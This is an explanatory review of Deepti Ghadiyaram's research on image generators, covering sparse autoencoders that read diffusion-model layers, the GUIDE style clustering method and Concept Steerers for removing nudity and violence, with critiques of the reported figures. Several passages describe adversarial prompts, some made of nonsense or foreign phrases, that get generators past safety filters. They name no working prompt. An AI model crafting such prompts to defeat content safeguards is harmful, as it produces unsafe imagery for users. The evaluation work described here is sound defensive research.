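# Deepti Ghadiyaram's research on the internals of image generators and vision-language models

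## Who Ghadiyaram is, and why the lab looks inside image generators

Deepti Ghadiyaram is an assistant professor of computer science at Boston University. She works on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. Much of her lab's recent work concerns image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture. The lab tries to separate the numbers inside a generator's network into parts that a person can recognise, such as a breed of dog or a photographic style. It then tries to use those parts, for example to keep nudity out of the pictures without retraining the generator. The lab took its main tool, the sparse autoencoder, from research on language models.

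Ghadiyaram's 2017 doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin dealt with algorithms that predict whether people will find an everyday photograph or video good or bad in quality. She then worked at Meta AI from October 2017 to January 2023. In a long curriculum vitae, Ghadiyaram (2025) lists two projects from that time that already concerned practical safety. One was a video-recognition system that moderated objectionable content on Instagram, and the other was a company-wide effort to measure and reduce unfairness in vision models. From May 2023 to October 2025 she worked at Runway, a company that makes video generators, on the quality and safety of generative models, according to Boston University's *Deepti Ghadiyaram*. She joined Boston University in July 2024. By the dates in her current CV, the two jobs overlapped for about fifteen months, and the lab's first papers on the internals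 of image generators list both affiliations.

Ghadiyaram used to describe the aim of her research as "safe, interpretable, and robust" computer vision. A newer short biography keeps interpretability but lists it with the reasoning and computational efficiency of multimodal systems, which handle more than one kind of input. That fits the lab's later work, such as *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), on how models combine pictures, text and sound. The omission of "safe" is little evidence of a change in her aims, because her current CV still lists safe and interpretable machine learning among her interests. Boston University's *Deepti Ghadiyaram, PhD* keeps the old phrase, and her department chair, George Kollios, also used it, as Barlow reported in *Boston University Names Seven Junior Faculty Career Development Professors* (2025).

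### The reasons the lab gives

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) opens with two behaviors of image generators that nobody can yet explain. A harmless prompt sometimes yields an unsafe image, and a very slight change to a prompt can yield a very different image. The paper gives no figures for either, and the one work it cites there, on "many-shot jailbreaking", is about language models. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) tests its method against attacks that provide better support. Those prompts often consist of foreign phrases or nonsense, and they still produce unsafe images even though they mean nothing to a reader.

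The second reason is control. If researchers knew which part of the network holds the breed of a dog and which part holds the texture of the grass, they could build editing tools that change a picture's style without changing its content. In the June 2025 webinar *Revealing and Leveraging the Visual Information in Diffusion Models*, Ghadiyaram (2025) described first finding the concepts related to safety and photographic style, then steering with them to give users more control over the result.

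Kim and Ghadiyaram also raise concerns about existing safety measures. Some developers add a filter to the pipeline. Others steer generation away from a region of the model's internal space that they have marked as unsafe, strip toxic words from the prompt, or alter the network's weights so that it can no longer draw the forbidden thing. Some of these measures are slow (one recent method adds almost nine seconds per image), and some degrade harmless images or stop them from matching benign prompts. Kim and Ghadiyaram suggest that these side effects occur because meaning is "interwoven across different layers" in ways nobody fully understands, so a fix aimed at one concept may shift others. They present this as a conjecture ("we posit"), inferred from the side effects visible in the images. The paper's main experiments compare finished images, not the network's internals before and after a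 fix.

Ghadiyaram had tried one of the heavier remedies herself. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), a Runway paper, she, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues retrained the open image generator Stable Diffusion on about 89,000 synthetic pictures of people, made from prompts that combined 57 ethnicities with 170 professions. In version 1.5, the number of women generated per man rose from 0.45 to 0.89, and the number of dark-skinned people per light-skinned person rose from 0.22 to 0.55. The same method did not change the gender ratio in the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The skin-tone result is much less reliable than the gender result, because the classifier used to count people agreed with hand labels 99.9% of the time on gender but only 63.4% of the time on skin tone. Two years later, Kim and Ghadiyaram named that paper's need for synthetic training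 data as one of the drawbacks their method avoids.

In this research, "safety" concerns nudity, violence and self-harm in generated pictures, whether "a doctor" always comes out as a light-skinned man, and how much control the user has. Ghadiyaram takes a slightly broader view in *IIIT-H’s alumna Deepti Ghadiyaram*, a March 2026 profile from IIIT Hyderabad, where she took her first degree, saying that when software runs in robots or other serious applications, "we should fully understand the errors that models can make". That is still an argument about reliability. The profile, the webinar abstract and the main text of the two papers on image generators don't mention catastrophic risk from AI, but this isn't evidence of her views on it either way.

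### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

These generators are diffusion models. They learn to estimate the noise added to an image, and they make new images by repeatedly estimating and removing noise.

For training, take an image *y*₀, draw some random noise *ε*, and mix the two:

*y*ₜ = √(1 − *β*ₜ) · *y*₀ + √*β*ₜ · *ε*

Here *t* is the timestep and *β*ₜ sets how much noise the mixture has at that timestep. At *t* = 0 the image is clean, and at *t* = 1000 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the timestep and the caption, and outputs an estimate of *ε*. The training loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

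If a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise drawn for it is −1, and *β*ₜ is 0.36, the mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. A noise estimate of −0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 on that pixel, while an estimate of exactly −1 would let us recover the original 0.5. Although the loss has no term for dogs or grass, a network almost has to learn a good deal about what they look like to estimate noise well across a huge range of photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore expect to find such knowledge inside the network.

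Generation runs the process backwards:

1. A text encoder, which is a separate network, turns the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. The program fills a grid with random noise. This is *t* = 1000.
3. The denoising network takes in the grid, the timestep and the numbers from the prompt, and estimates the noise.
4. A fixed rule removes part of the estimated noise. The result goes back to step 3 with a smaller *t*, until *t* reaches 0.

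Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, then uses a decoder to expand the result into pixels. The two main designs for the denoising network are the U-Net, which uses convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), and the diffusion transformer, which uses attention to update each part of the image with information from every other part.

Each layer of the denoising network computes a new set of numbers, called activations, at each timestep, so a researcher studying the network has to choose both a layer and a timestep. The text encoder is simpler to study because it has no timesteps. Kim and colleagues study the denoising network, while Kim and Ghadiyaram work on the text encoder, partly because many generators share the same few text encoders, so a tool made for one encoder can work with several generators.

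### How a k-sparse autoencoder works

The activations of one layer are a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and Kim and colleagues judge that in networks this complex, researchers cannot read concepts directly from them. Earlier researchers mostly visualized the activations one image at a time. The best-known analysis of this kind, in the paper on the editing method Plug-and-Play, covered only 20 images of human-like figures. The lab wanted a vocabulary that would apply across a collection of images.

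A k-sparse autoencoder, or k-SAE, is a small network that learns one. It has an encoder and a decoder, and its job is to rebuild the activations *x* from a handful of entries in a large dictionary:

*z* = TopK( *E*(*x* − *b*) + *c* )

*x̂* = *D z* + *b*

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

The encoder subtracts a learned offset *b*. It then multiplies by the matrix *E*, which gives one score for each entry, or feature, in the dictionary, and adds a second offset *c*. The top-k rule keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies the result by the matrix *D*, whose columns are the features themselves, and adds *b* back. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the loss small.

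As a small example, let *x* be (3, 5), *b* be (1, 1) and *c* be zero, and let the dictionary have four features with *k* = 1. Subtracting *b* from *x* gives (2, 4). For simplicity, the encoder scores each feature by multiplying (2, 4) by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After the top-k rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
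| B | (0, 1) | 4.0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| D | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |

The rule keeps only C, so the decoder returns 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (3.64, 4.52). The true value is (3, 5), so the errors are 0.64 and 0.48, and the loss is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. Keeping B instead would have given a loss of 4, and keeping A a loss of 16. If many inputs resemble this one, training will turn C slightly towards (2, 4) and the loss will fall further.

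The k-SAE learns C without a label, so a researcher works out what C means by looking at the images that give it its highest scores. If they are all Samoyeds, C is a Samoyed feature. Researchers hope for *monosemantic* features, which respond to a single concept a person can recognise. But the loss only rewards rebuilding the input well using only a few features, so researchers have to check each time whether the resulting features make sense to people.

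The real dictionaries are much larger. Kim and colleagues pool the activations of a Stable Diffusion layer over all positions in the picture, which leaves 1,280 numbers per image, and they set *k* to 32. To remove unsafe content, Kim and Ghadiyaram use a dictionary of 3,072 features, four times as many as the text encoder has numbers per token. They also set *k* to 32, so about one feature in a hundred is active at a time. It is common for many features to stop responding to anything, so at each training step they pick 256 of these "dead" features and add a second, smaller loss that trains them to reconstruct what the live features missed.

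### Where the method came from

The idea of describing an image by a few items from a large dictionary is much older than image generators. Olshausen and Field set it out in 1997 as an account of the primary visual cortex, V1, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set: A strategy employed by V1?* ("Overcomplete" means that the dictionary has more entries than the input has numbers, like the four features for two numbers above.) Kim and colleagues take their motivation from this paper and call it "physiologically proven" that human vision codes sparsely, although the paper's title presents this as a question. The k-SAE does not depend on whether human vision works this way.

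An ordinary sparse autoencoder keeps most of its features inactive by adding a penalty to the loss, but the penalty makes training difficult. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey dropped the penalty in *K-sparse autoencoders* and kept only the *k* largest activations. Both of the lab's papers use this top-k rule.

Work on language models made sparse autoencoders popular as a way of reading a network. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (*Towards monosemanticity*) and Cunningham and colleagues (*Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models*) trained them on language models' activations and found many features with a recognisable meaning. The lab took the offset *b* and the concern about dead features from Bricken and colleagues, and it cites Cunningham and colleagues mainly as evidence that the approach works. Both papers still relied on the penalty. In 2024, Gao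 and colleagues at OpenAI brought the top-k rule to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with an extra loss for dead features much like the one in *Concept Steerers*. Their set-up is the closest of these predecessors to the lab's.

Others were applying the method to vision at about the same time. In separate posts in 2024, Daujotas and Fry applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and another group used it to track how the prompt enters a U-Net. Kim and colleagues left the prompt blank and studied what information the denoising network contains about the image itself at each layer and timestep.

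## Reading what diffusion models represent

To find out what each layer represents, Kim and colleagues used labeled photographs, such as pets sorted by breed. They added the amount of noise that matches a chosen timestep, ran the denoising network on the result, and recorded one layer's activations. They then trained a separate k-SAE for each dataset, layer and timestep. For Stable Diffusion, each k-SAE learned a dictionary of 81,920 features, 64 times as many as its 1,280 inputs.

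Most of the experiments use the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image to a small grid, called the bottleneck, and the second half enlarges it in stages. Kim and colleagues studied the bottleneck and the outputs of the next three stages, which they call up_ft0, up_ft1 and up_ft2. They left out the first half because its information also reaches the second half through direct connections.

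### Where the breed of a dog shows up

The bottleneck features that Kim and colleagues show respond to composition. One responds to animals on a blanket and another to dogs seen from the side, whatever the breed. At up_ft1, one feature responds to Persian cats and another to Newfoundland dogs. At up_ft2, the features shown respond to color and texture, such as a grass background. Kim and colleagues describe this progression as coarse to fine and back to coarse. "Coarse" refers to categories here, so grass counts as coarse despite its fine visual detail, because it doesn't narrow down the breed.

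Two measurements back up the pictures. For label purity, Kim and colleagues took the 1,000 most active features, found the ten images that excite each one most, and computed the standard deviation of those images' class labels. A low average means pure features. For the other, they trained a small convolutional classifier, Diff-C, to name the class from the same layer's activations. Diff-C sees the activations before pooling, so it also knows where in the picture each one occurred. These are the results at *t* = 25, where the image is almost clean:

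| Layer | Label spread, pets | Diff-C accuracy, pets | Label spread, Caltech-101 | Diff-C accuracy, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 69.97% | 9.35 | 87.59% |
| up_ft0 | 9.90 | 73.29% | 15.65 | 86.54% |
| up_ft1 | 8.59 | 88.61% | 21.33 | 87.72% |
| up_ft2 | 9.67 | 81.63% | 25.61 | 81.07% |

On pets, up_ft1 does best on both measures. Diff-C also peaks there on photographs of aircraft, which it has to classify by model. Kim and colleagues report 65.07% at up_ft1 and between 50% and 52% at the other three layers.

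Caltech-101 is a collection of very different objects, such as elephants and sailing ships. Its features have the purest labels at the bottleneck, and the label spread grows at every later stage. ImageNet, a much larger collection, follows the same order, with the spread rising from 25.35 at the bottleneck to 36.38 at up_ft2. Kim and colleagues suggest that overall shape is enough to tell an elephant from a ship, and that the bottleneck represents it compactly. The up_ft1 features they show for Caltech-101 respond to sketches or to objects on a white background. So the coarse-to-fine-to-coarse pattern applies to telling similar things apart, not to separating categories as different as elephants and ships.

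On Caltech-101, Diff-C does equally well on up_ft1 and the bottleneck, even though the label spread at up_ft1 is more than twice as large. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate the match when they write that their analyses "align perfectly" across datasets and tasks. A layer can contain enough information to identify an object even if its most active features sort images by something else.

Diff-C is 19 points more accurate on pets at up_ft1 than at the bottleneck, but some of that advantage may come from the extra detail in up_ft1's grid of 32 × 32 positions, which is much finer than the bottleneck's. The k-SAE receives 1,280 pooled numbers from either layer, and its advantage at up_ft1 is much smaller.

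### What the label spread measures

Class labels are arbitrary numbers, so their standard deviation depends on how the classes are numbered. Suppose the 37 pet breeds are numbered 0 to 36 in alphabetical order. A feature whose top ten images are five Newfoundland dogs (22) and five Persian cats (23) has a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes it look almost perfectly pure. A feature with five Abyssinian cats (0) and five Sphynx cats (33) has a standard deviation of 16.5. Nine Newfoundlands and one Abyssinian give 6.6, even though nine of the ten images show the same breed.

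Averaging over 1,000 features smooths out much of this, so comparing layers on the same dataset still makes sense. But the best layer's average spread of 8.59 is only 14 to 18% below chance. Ten pet photographs picked at random would have a spread of about 10.0 or 10.5, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. The average would be the same if about one feature in six picked out a single breed and the rest ignored breed altogether. The clean Persian and Newfoundland features are real examples, but the typical feature is probably much less clean.

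The size of the dictionary may be part of the reason. The pet collection has about 7,400 photographs, less than a tenth of the number of features in the dictionary. With 32 features active per photograph, each feature would respond to about three photographs on average if every feature were in use, which is too few to fill a top ten. Features that never respond raise the average for the rest, so the 1,000 most active surely respond to more photographs than this, but Kim and colleagues don't report how many more.

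Kim and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't depend on numbering. They showed GPT-4o the top ten images for each of the 100 most active features and asked whether the common pattern was specific to a class, moderately detailed, very coarse or absent. GPT-4o chose "class-specific" for 47% of the features at up_ft1, against 25% at the bottleneck, 33% at up_ft0 and 28% at up_ft2. They rely mainly on label purity, warning that GPT-4o's answers are noisy and change with the wording of the prompt. Still, the ranking supports their main claim about up_ft1. Counting how many of the ten images share a breed would have been a better test than either measure.

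### Timesteps and network designs

The choice of timestep matters less than the choice of layer, at least while there is little noise. For pets at up_ft1, the label spread is 8.99 at *t* = 0, 8.59 at *t* = 25 and 8.94 at *t* = 200. Diff-C's accuracy stays between 86.89% and 88.61% over the same range. Results on Caltech-101 are best with somewhat more noise. At the bottleneck, the spread falls from 11.91 at *t* = 0 to 8.17 at *t* = 200. Kim and colleagues suspect that some noise makes the activations more general, but they leave the question open. By *t* = 500, the features they show for pets concern texture and low light.

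They then compared different generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has nearly the same number of parameters as version 1.5 but a different text encoder and different training data. It is clearly less accurate on pets, with 84.74% at up_ft1 and only 56.80% at the bottleneck. DeepFloyd-IF, which removes noise directly from pixels instead of from a compressed image, reaches 84.08% at up_ft1 and loses more accuracy as the noise increases.

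The diffusion transformer, DiT, has a row of 28 similar blocks instead of a bottleneck. Its middle is best for recognizing breeds, with a label spread of 9.05 at block 14, lower than at block 6 (10.18) or block 22 (9.84). Diff-C's accuracy at block 14 is 88.61%, the same as at up_ft1 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two designs differ more in how they lay out information. Kim and colleagues colored each position in the picture according to the three strongest patterns of variation in the model's activations. Objects and their parts stood out as separate patches in the U-Net, while the colors blended across the picture in DiT. They also found no DiT features for composition, such as dogs seen from the side.

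This fits what one would expect from convolutions and attention, but it is weak evidence that the design causes the difference, because the models were also trained on different data. DiT was trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a hundred dog breeds, and Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures from the web. The purity figures for DiT are also sensitive to image size. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with smaller images, all five blocks scored between 10.06 and 10.36, about what random photographs would give.

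### How Diff-C compares with other classifiers

Kim and colleagues also present Diff-C as a good classifier in its own right, but they compare it with zero-shot models, which have seen no labeled examples from the task. Diff-C has 40 million parameters of its own, trained on labeled images of pets and aircraft. It reaches 88.69% on pets and 65.07% on aircraft, against 87.3% and 26.04% for Diffusion Classifier, an earlier method that also uses Stable Diffusion. Diffusion Classifier tries each class name as a prompt and picks the one that gives the best noise estimate. The larger CLIP model in the comparison, which is also zero-shot, still beats Diff-C on pets, with 94.39%.

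A fairer comparison is with a trained classifier that uses features from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 2.0. It is larger than Diff-C but gets only 75.9% on pets and 35.2% on aircraft. This supports looking for a good layer before building a bigger classifier, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

Kim and colleagues report that Diffusion Classifier takes about 24 seconds per image and Diff-C takes 0.13 seconds. They call this a speedup of four orders of magnitude, but it is only about 185-fold, a little over two orders of magnitude. The claim also appears in the published conference version, where they note in a footnote that Diff-C first needs training.

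Most of these results use an empty prompt. When CLIP first predicts the breed and its prediction is added to the prompt, accuracy at the bottleneck rises from 69.97% to 85.25%. Much of that gain may come from CLIP's prediction reaching Diff-C through the prompt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts give an unfair advantage.

### Sorting images by style

The sketches and white backgrounds that got in the way of recognizing objects on Caltech-101 are useful for a different problem. A classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons often does badly on sketches, because it has never seen that style. Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, asked whether diffusion models could help by sorting the training images into styles without any style labels. Their method, GUIDE, does not use a k-SAE. It works as follows:

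1. Run each training image through a frozen diffusion model at *t* = 50 and average one layer's activations into a single list of numbers.
2. Sort the images into groups with similar activations, using the standard K-means algorithm, and keep each group's average.
3. Translate each average into the terms of an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-50, using a regression that the program refits from time to time during training.
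4. Attach the translated average to the ResNet-50's own description of each image in the group, and train the final classifier on both.

For a new image, the program finds the nearest group and attaches that group's average, which gives the classifier some information about what kind of picture it is classifying.

To see whether the groups match real styles, Thomas and Ghadiyaram used normalized mutual information:

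NMI(*U*, *V*) = 2 · *I*(*U*, *V*) / (*H*(*U*) + *H*(*V*))

*U* is the group an image falls into, and *V* is its true style. *I* is the information they share, and *H* is the amount of variation in each. The score is 0 if the groups are unrelated to style and 1 if they match it exactly. Unlike the label spread, the score doesn't change when somebody renumbers the labels.

On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, groups from DiT score 0.85 for style and those from Stable Diffusion 2.1 score 0.82, compared with 0.54 for CLIP's. The diffusion groups hardly match the objects in the pictures, scoring 0.08, while ResNet-50's score 0.29. Thomas and Ghadiyaram suggest that training a model to remove noise doesn't require it to group all dogs together, so its groups can form mainly by style.

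In a supplementary test, a small classifier trained to name an image's style from a model's activations was right 98.89% of the time with DiT and 98.29% with CLIP. CLIP's activations therefore contain nearly as much information about these styles as DiT's, but grouping images by overall similarity doesn't reveal it.

DiT and Stable Diffusion capture different kinds of variation well. DiT is better at separating photos by the collection they come from, scoring 0.58 to Stable Diffusion's 0.26 on the VLCS dataset. Stable Diffusion is better at separating wildlife photos by camera location, scoring 0.55 to DiT's 0.22 on TerraIncognita. This fits the contrast in *Revelio* between a transformer that represents the whole scene and a U-Net that keeps local detail, though the two models also differ in training data.

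The table shows accuracy on styles or locations that the classifier had not seen in training. The ordinary classifier learns from all the training images without grouping them. MIRO is an earlier method that, like GUIDE, needs no style labels.

| Dataset | What varies | Ordinary classifier | GUIDE with DiT | GUIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.1 | MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 83.8 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
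| VLCS | Source collection | 76.6 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product images, photos | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 47.0 | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from doodles to photos | 44.1 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.3 |
| Average | | 63.7 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 |

Thomas and Ghadiyaram's headline gain of 2.6 points comes from choosing the better of two diffusion models for each dataset after seeing the results. With Stable Diffusion alone, the gain is 2.2 points, and GUIDE ties with MIRO. They also chose the number of groups based on accuracy on the test images, which a user facing a new style couldn't do. Both choices make the results look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

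The groups also account for only part of the gain. On PACS, attaching the group averages without the translation in step 3 adds only 0.5 points, while the full method adds 3.3. With a stronger training recipe, the ordinary classifier reaches 88.0, and GUIDE raises that to 89.2. The improvement holds up better under that recipe on TerraIncognita, where accuracy rises from 50.7 to 53.6.

### Untrained networks and single neurons

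A feature can be recognizable without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained k-SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with randomized weights. They used the same settings as *Revelio*, with *k* = 32 and a dictionary 64 times the size of the input. Another language model then described each feature and predicted, from the description alone, which pieces of text activated it.

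In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. The test still worked, since the score dropped almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave every word fragment new random numbers each time it appeared. But features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular word fragments, while those in the trained network became less tied to single fragments in later layers. One possible explanation for the similar scores is that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network passes on.

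These experiments concern language models, but photographs have structure too. An untrained U-Net would still respond differently to a white background and a lawn, so a k-SAE might well find features for both. Even a breed feature could partly be a color feature, since Samoyeds are white and many Newfoundlands are black. Neither *Revelio* nor its supplement includes an untrained network for comparison. Diff-C's accuracy at the bottleneck differs by 13 points between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, which are nearly the same size. That is some evidence that training matters, but it doesn't show how many of the k-SAE's features would also appear in an untrained network.

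A second challenge is that the k-SAE may be unnecessary. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate what they represent. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. After ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, Cammarata also found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where earlier work had found almost none.

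Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic by looking at what a neuron adds to a language model's output, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to a summary of press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, explaining a single prediction may require reading a great many of them.

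None of this work examined a diffusion model. The neurons are also units inside a network's layers, while *Revelio* analyzes the layers' outputs, so the percentages don't carry over. A similar comparison would take little compute, though. One could rank the pet photographs by each of the 1,280 raw numbers at up_ft1 and compute the label spread as for the k-SAE's features. Kim and colleagues don't report this either. If the raw numbers were just as pure, the k-SAE would add little to our understanding of that layer. Diff-C and GUIDE don't use a k-SAE, so the comparison wouldn't affect their results.

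## Changing what diffusion models generate

A layer's activations can contain information about a dog's breed that the network doesn't use when it draws the dog. To find out whether a feature affects the picture, researchers have to change it and look at the result. In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram change the activations of the text encoder, mainly to keep nudity and violence out of the pictures.

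### How Concept Steerers works

The method has four steps:

1. Train a k-SAE on the text encoder's activations for a collection of prompts.
2. Describe a concept in words, such as "winter", and run the words through the text encoder. Call the resulting activations *v*.
3. Encode *v* with the k-SAE, multiply the feature scores by the steering strength *λ*, and decode them.
4. Add the result to the activations *x* of the user's prompt, token by token, and generate the image as usual.

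A positive *λ* strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. With the same *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* as before:

*z* = max(0, *E*(*v* − *b*) + *c*)

*x*′ = *x* + *D*(*λz*)

Kim and Ghadiyaram use the top-k rule to train the k-SAE but switch it off for steering, because they found that the rule can discard information needed both to remove the concept and to keep the image looking good.

In the four-feature dictionary from the earlier example, a concept with activations *v* = (3, 5) again has scores of 2, 4, 4.4 and −0.8. Without the top-k rule, features A, B and C all stay active, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) + 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.64, 7.52). If the prompt's activations are (4, 6) and *λ* is −0.5, the steered activations are (4 − 2.32, 6 − 3.76) = (1.68, 2.24).

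The shift depends on the concept and on *λ*, but not on the prompt. The program subtracts the same numbers whether a prompt is harmless or dangerous, so it doesn't need to classify prompts. It also needs to run the k-SAE only once per concept, which is partly why the method is fast.

Kim and Ghadiyaram steer the text encoder instead of the image network partly because users can name the concept in ordinary words. They also hope to reuse one k-SAE across generators, but they don't test this, since they train a new k-SAE for each of the three generators in the paper.

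### Removing nudity and violence

The main test uses I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Kim and Ghadiyaram describe nudity with a list of nine terms for nakedness and body parts. With *λ* at −0.5, the attack success rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 falls from 17.8% to 0.36%, or from about 837 images to 17.

They also use four sets of adversarial prompts, which other researchers designed to get past safety measures. With *λ* at −0.7, the average success rate falls from 87.05% to 4.28%. (The four starting rates in their table actually average 88.05%.)

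The table compares this with other methods. FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their captions, so higher is better. Both scores were measured using ordinary, harmless captions.

| Method | Changes the model's weights? | I2P | Adversarial average | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
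| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | | 17.8% | 87.05% | 16.71 | 31.3 |
| MACE | Yes, by retraining | 1.51% | 1.68% | 16.80 | 28.7 |
| RECE | Yes, without retraining | 0.72% | 11.40% | 17.74 | 30.2 |
| Negative prompt | No | 0.74% | 26.98% | 18.33 | 30.1 |
| SAFREE | No | 1.45% | 33.52% | 19.32 | 30.1 |
| TraSCE | No | 0.45% | 5.75% | 17.41 | 29.9 |
| Concept Steerers | No | 0.36% | 4.28% | 18.67 | 30.8 |

Kim and Ghadiyaram describe their method, Concept Steerers, as the most robust overall, but MACE does better on the adversarial prompts. Concept Steerers leads only among methods that don't change the model's weights. MACE's images match harmless captions less well, however.

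Concept Steerers has a small lead over TraSCE. On I2P the difference is about four images. On the adversarial prompts the lead comes mostly from one set, MMA-Diffusion, where the rate is 6.00% for Concept Steerers and 16.60% for TraSCE. TraSCE does better on two of the other three sets. Speed is a better reason to prefer Concept Steerers, which raises the time per image from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds, while TraSCE takes 15.62.

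Kim and Ghadiyaram report an improvement of 20.01% in the abstract and identify it in the main text as the margin over SAFREE, but the table shows a margin of 29.24 points. The margins they state over RECE and TraSCE, 4.48 and 1.23 points, are also smaller than the 7.12 and 1.47 in the table. The smaller figures may be left over from an earlier version of the experiments. The errors make the method look worse than the table does.

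A more serious problem is that Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the k-SAE on the same I2P prompts they test it on. They also report the layer, dictionary size and *λ* with the best success rate on those prompts, so 0.36% is probably optimistic. The adversarial prompts are better evidence, because the k-SAE wasn't trained on them. But one of the four sets came from attacks on two rival methods, and the paper includes no attack designed against Concept Steerers itself. Someone who knew the shift might find prompts that compensate for it.

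Violence is much harder to remove. A detector still found it in 43.73% of the steered images generated from 750 adversarial prompts. Kim and Ghadiyaram call this result competitive. Only one other method, SLD-Max, did slightly better, but it damages ordinary images far more, with an FID of 28.75.

To check whether their method damages harmless images, the researchers asked 22 volunteers to compare images from the original model with nudity-steered versions, using 50 images in total. The volunteers preferred the steered image 44.7% of the time, the original 44.9%, and neither 10.4%. They judged only visual quality, so the study doesn't test whether steering changes what the picture shows. The CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.3 to 30.8, which suggests that steered images still match ordinary captions almost as well.

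### Layer, dictionary size and style

The best layer of the text encoder is the tenth of twelve, though the pattern differs for nudity and violence:

| Layer | Nudity, I2P prompts | Violence, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.85% | 85.46% |
| 6 | 1.72% | 82.13% |
| 8 | 0.45% | 83.86% |
| 10 | 0.36% | 43.73% |
| 12 | 1.02% | 43.86% |

Kim and Ghadiyaram's explanation is that later layers represent more abstract meaning. This fits the violence results well, but for nudity, layer 8 works almost as well as layer 10 and better than layer 12.

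Dictionary size has very little effect on the rate, which is 0.36% with the smallest dictionary (3,072 features) and 0.53% with the largest (49,152), a difference of about eight images. The strength matters more, as the rate falls steadily from 2.59% at *λ* = −0.1 to 0.36% at −0.5, the strongest setting in that test.

The same formula can also change a picture's style. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained another k-SAE on about 4,000 ChatGPT-written prompts covering 40 photographic styles. Steering with "minimalist" simplifies a landscape at positive *λ* and fills it with detail at negative *λ*. On the faster SDXL-Turbo, they steer a forest toward low light, a car toward blue and a close-up of a dog toward a full-body view. The only evidence they give for style control is example pictures.

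They trained the k-SAE for SDXL-Turbo on I2P prompts and suggest that it learned about seasons and framing from stray words such as "winter" and "full shot". But the text encoder already represents "winter" before the k-SAE does anything, so the effect might come mostly from the encoder.

### Steering without a k-SAE

The natural control is to add *λv*, the plain representation of the concept, without passing it through a k-SAE. Kim and Ghadiyaram try this in an appendix, along with two variants that also remove either the offset *b* or the k-SAE's reconstruction error. In the pictures they show, all three leave some unsafe content or spoil the image, but Kim and Ghadiyaram report no success rates.

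They also don't describe searching for the best *λ* for each variant, which could matter because the shifts differ in size. In the example above, the decoded concept (4.64, 7.52) is about one and a half times as long as the plain one, (3, 5), so the same *λ* steers more strongly with the k-SAE than without it. A fair comparison would try several values of *λ* for each variant and plot the success rate against image quality.

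With the top-k rule off, any number of the 3,072 features can contribute to the shift, so removing nudity doesn't require a single feature for nudity. The experiments therefore show that the complete method works, but not that it works because the k-SAE found monosemantic features.

Researchers have studied the same question more thoroughly in language models, with mixed results. On the steering tasks in the *AxBench* benchmark (2025), prompting and fine-tuning both clearly beat sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that performance depends heavily on picking the right features. When they used labeled data to select and name features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

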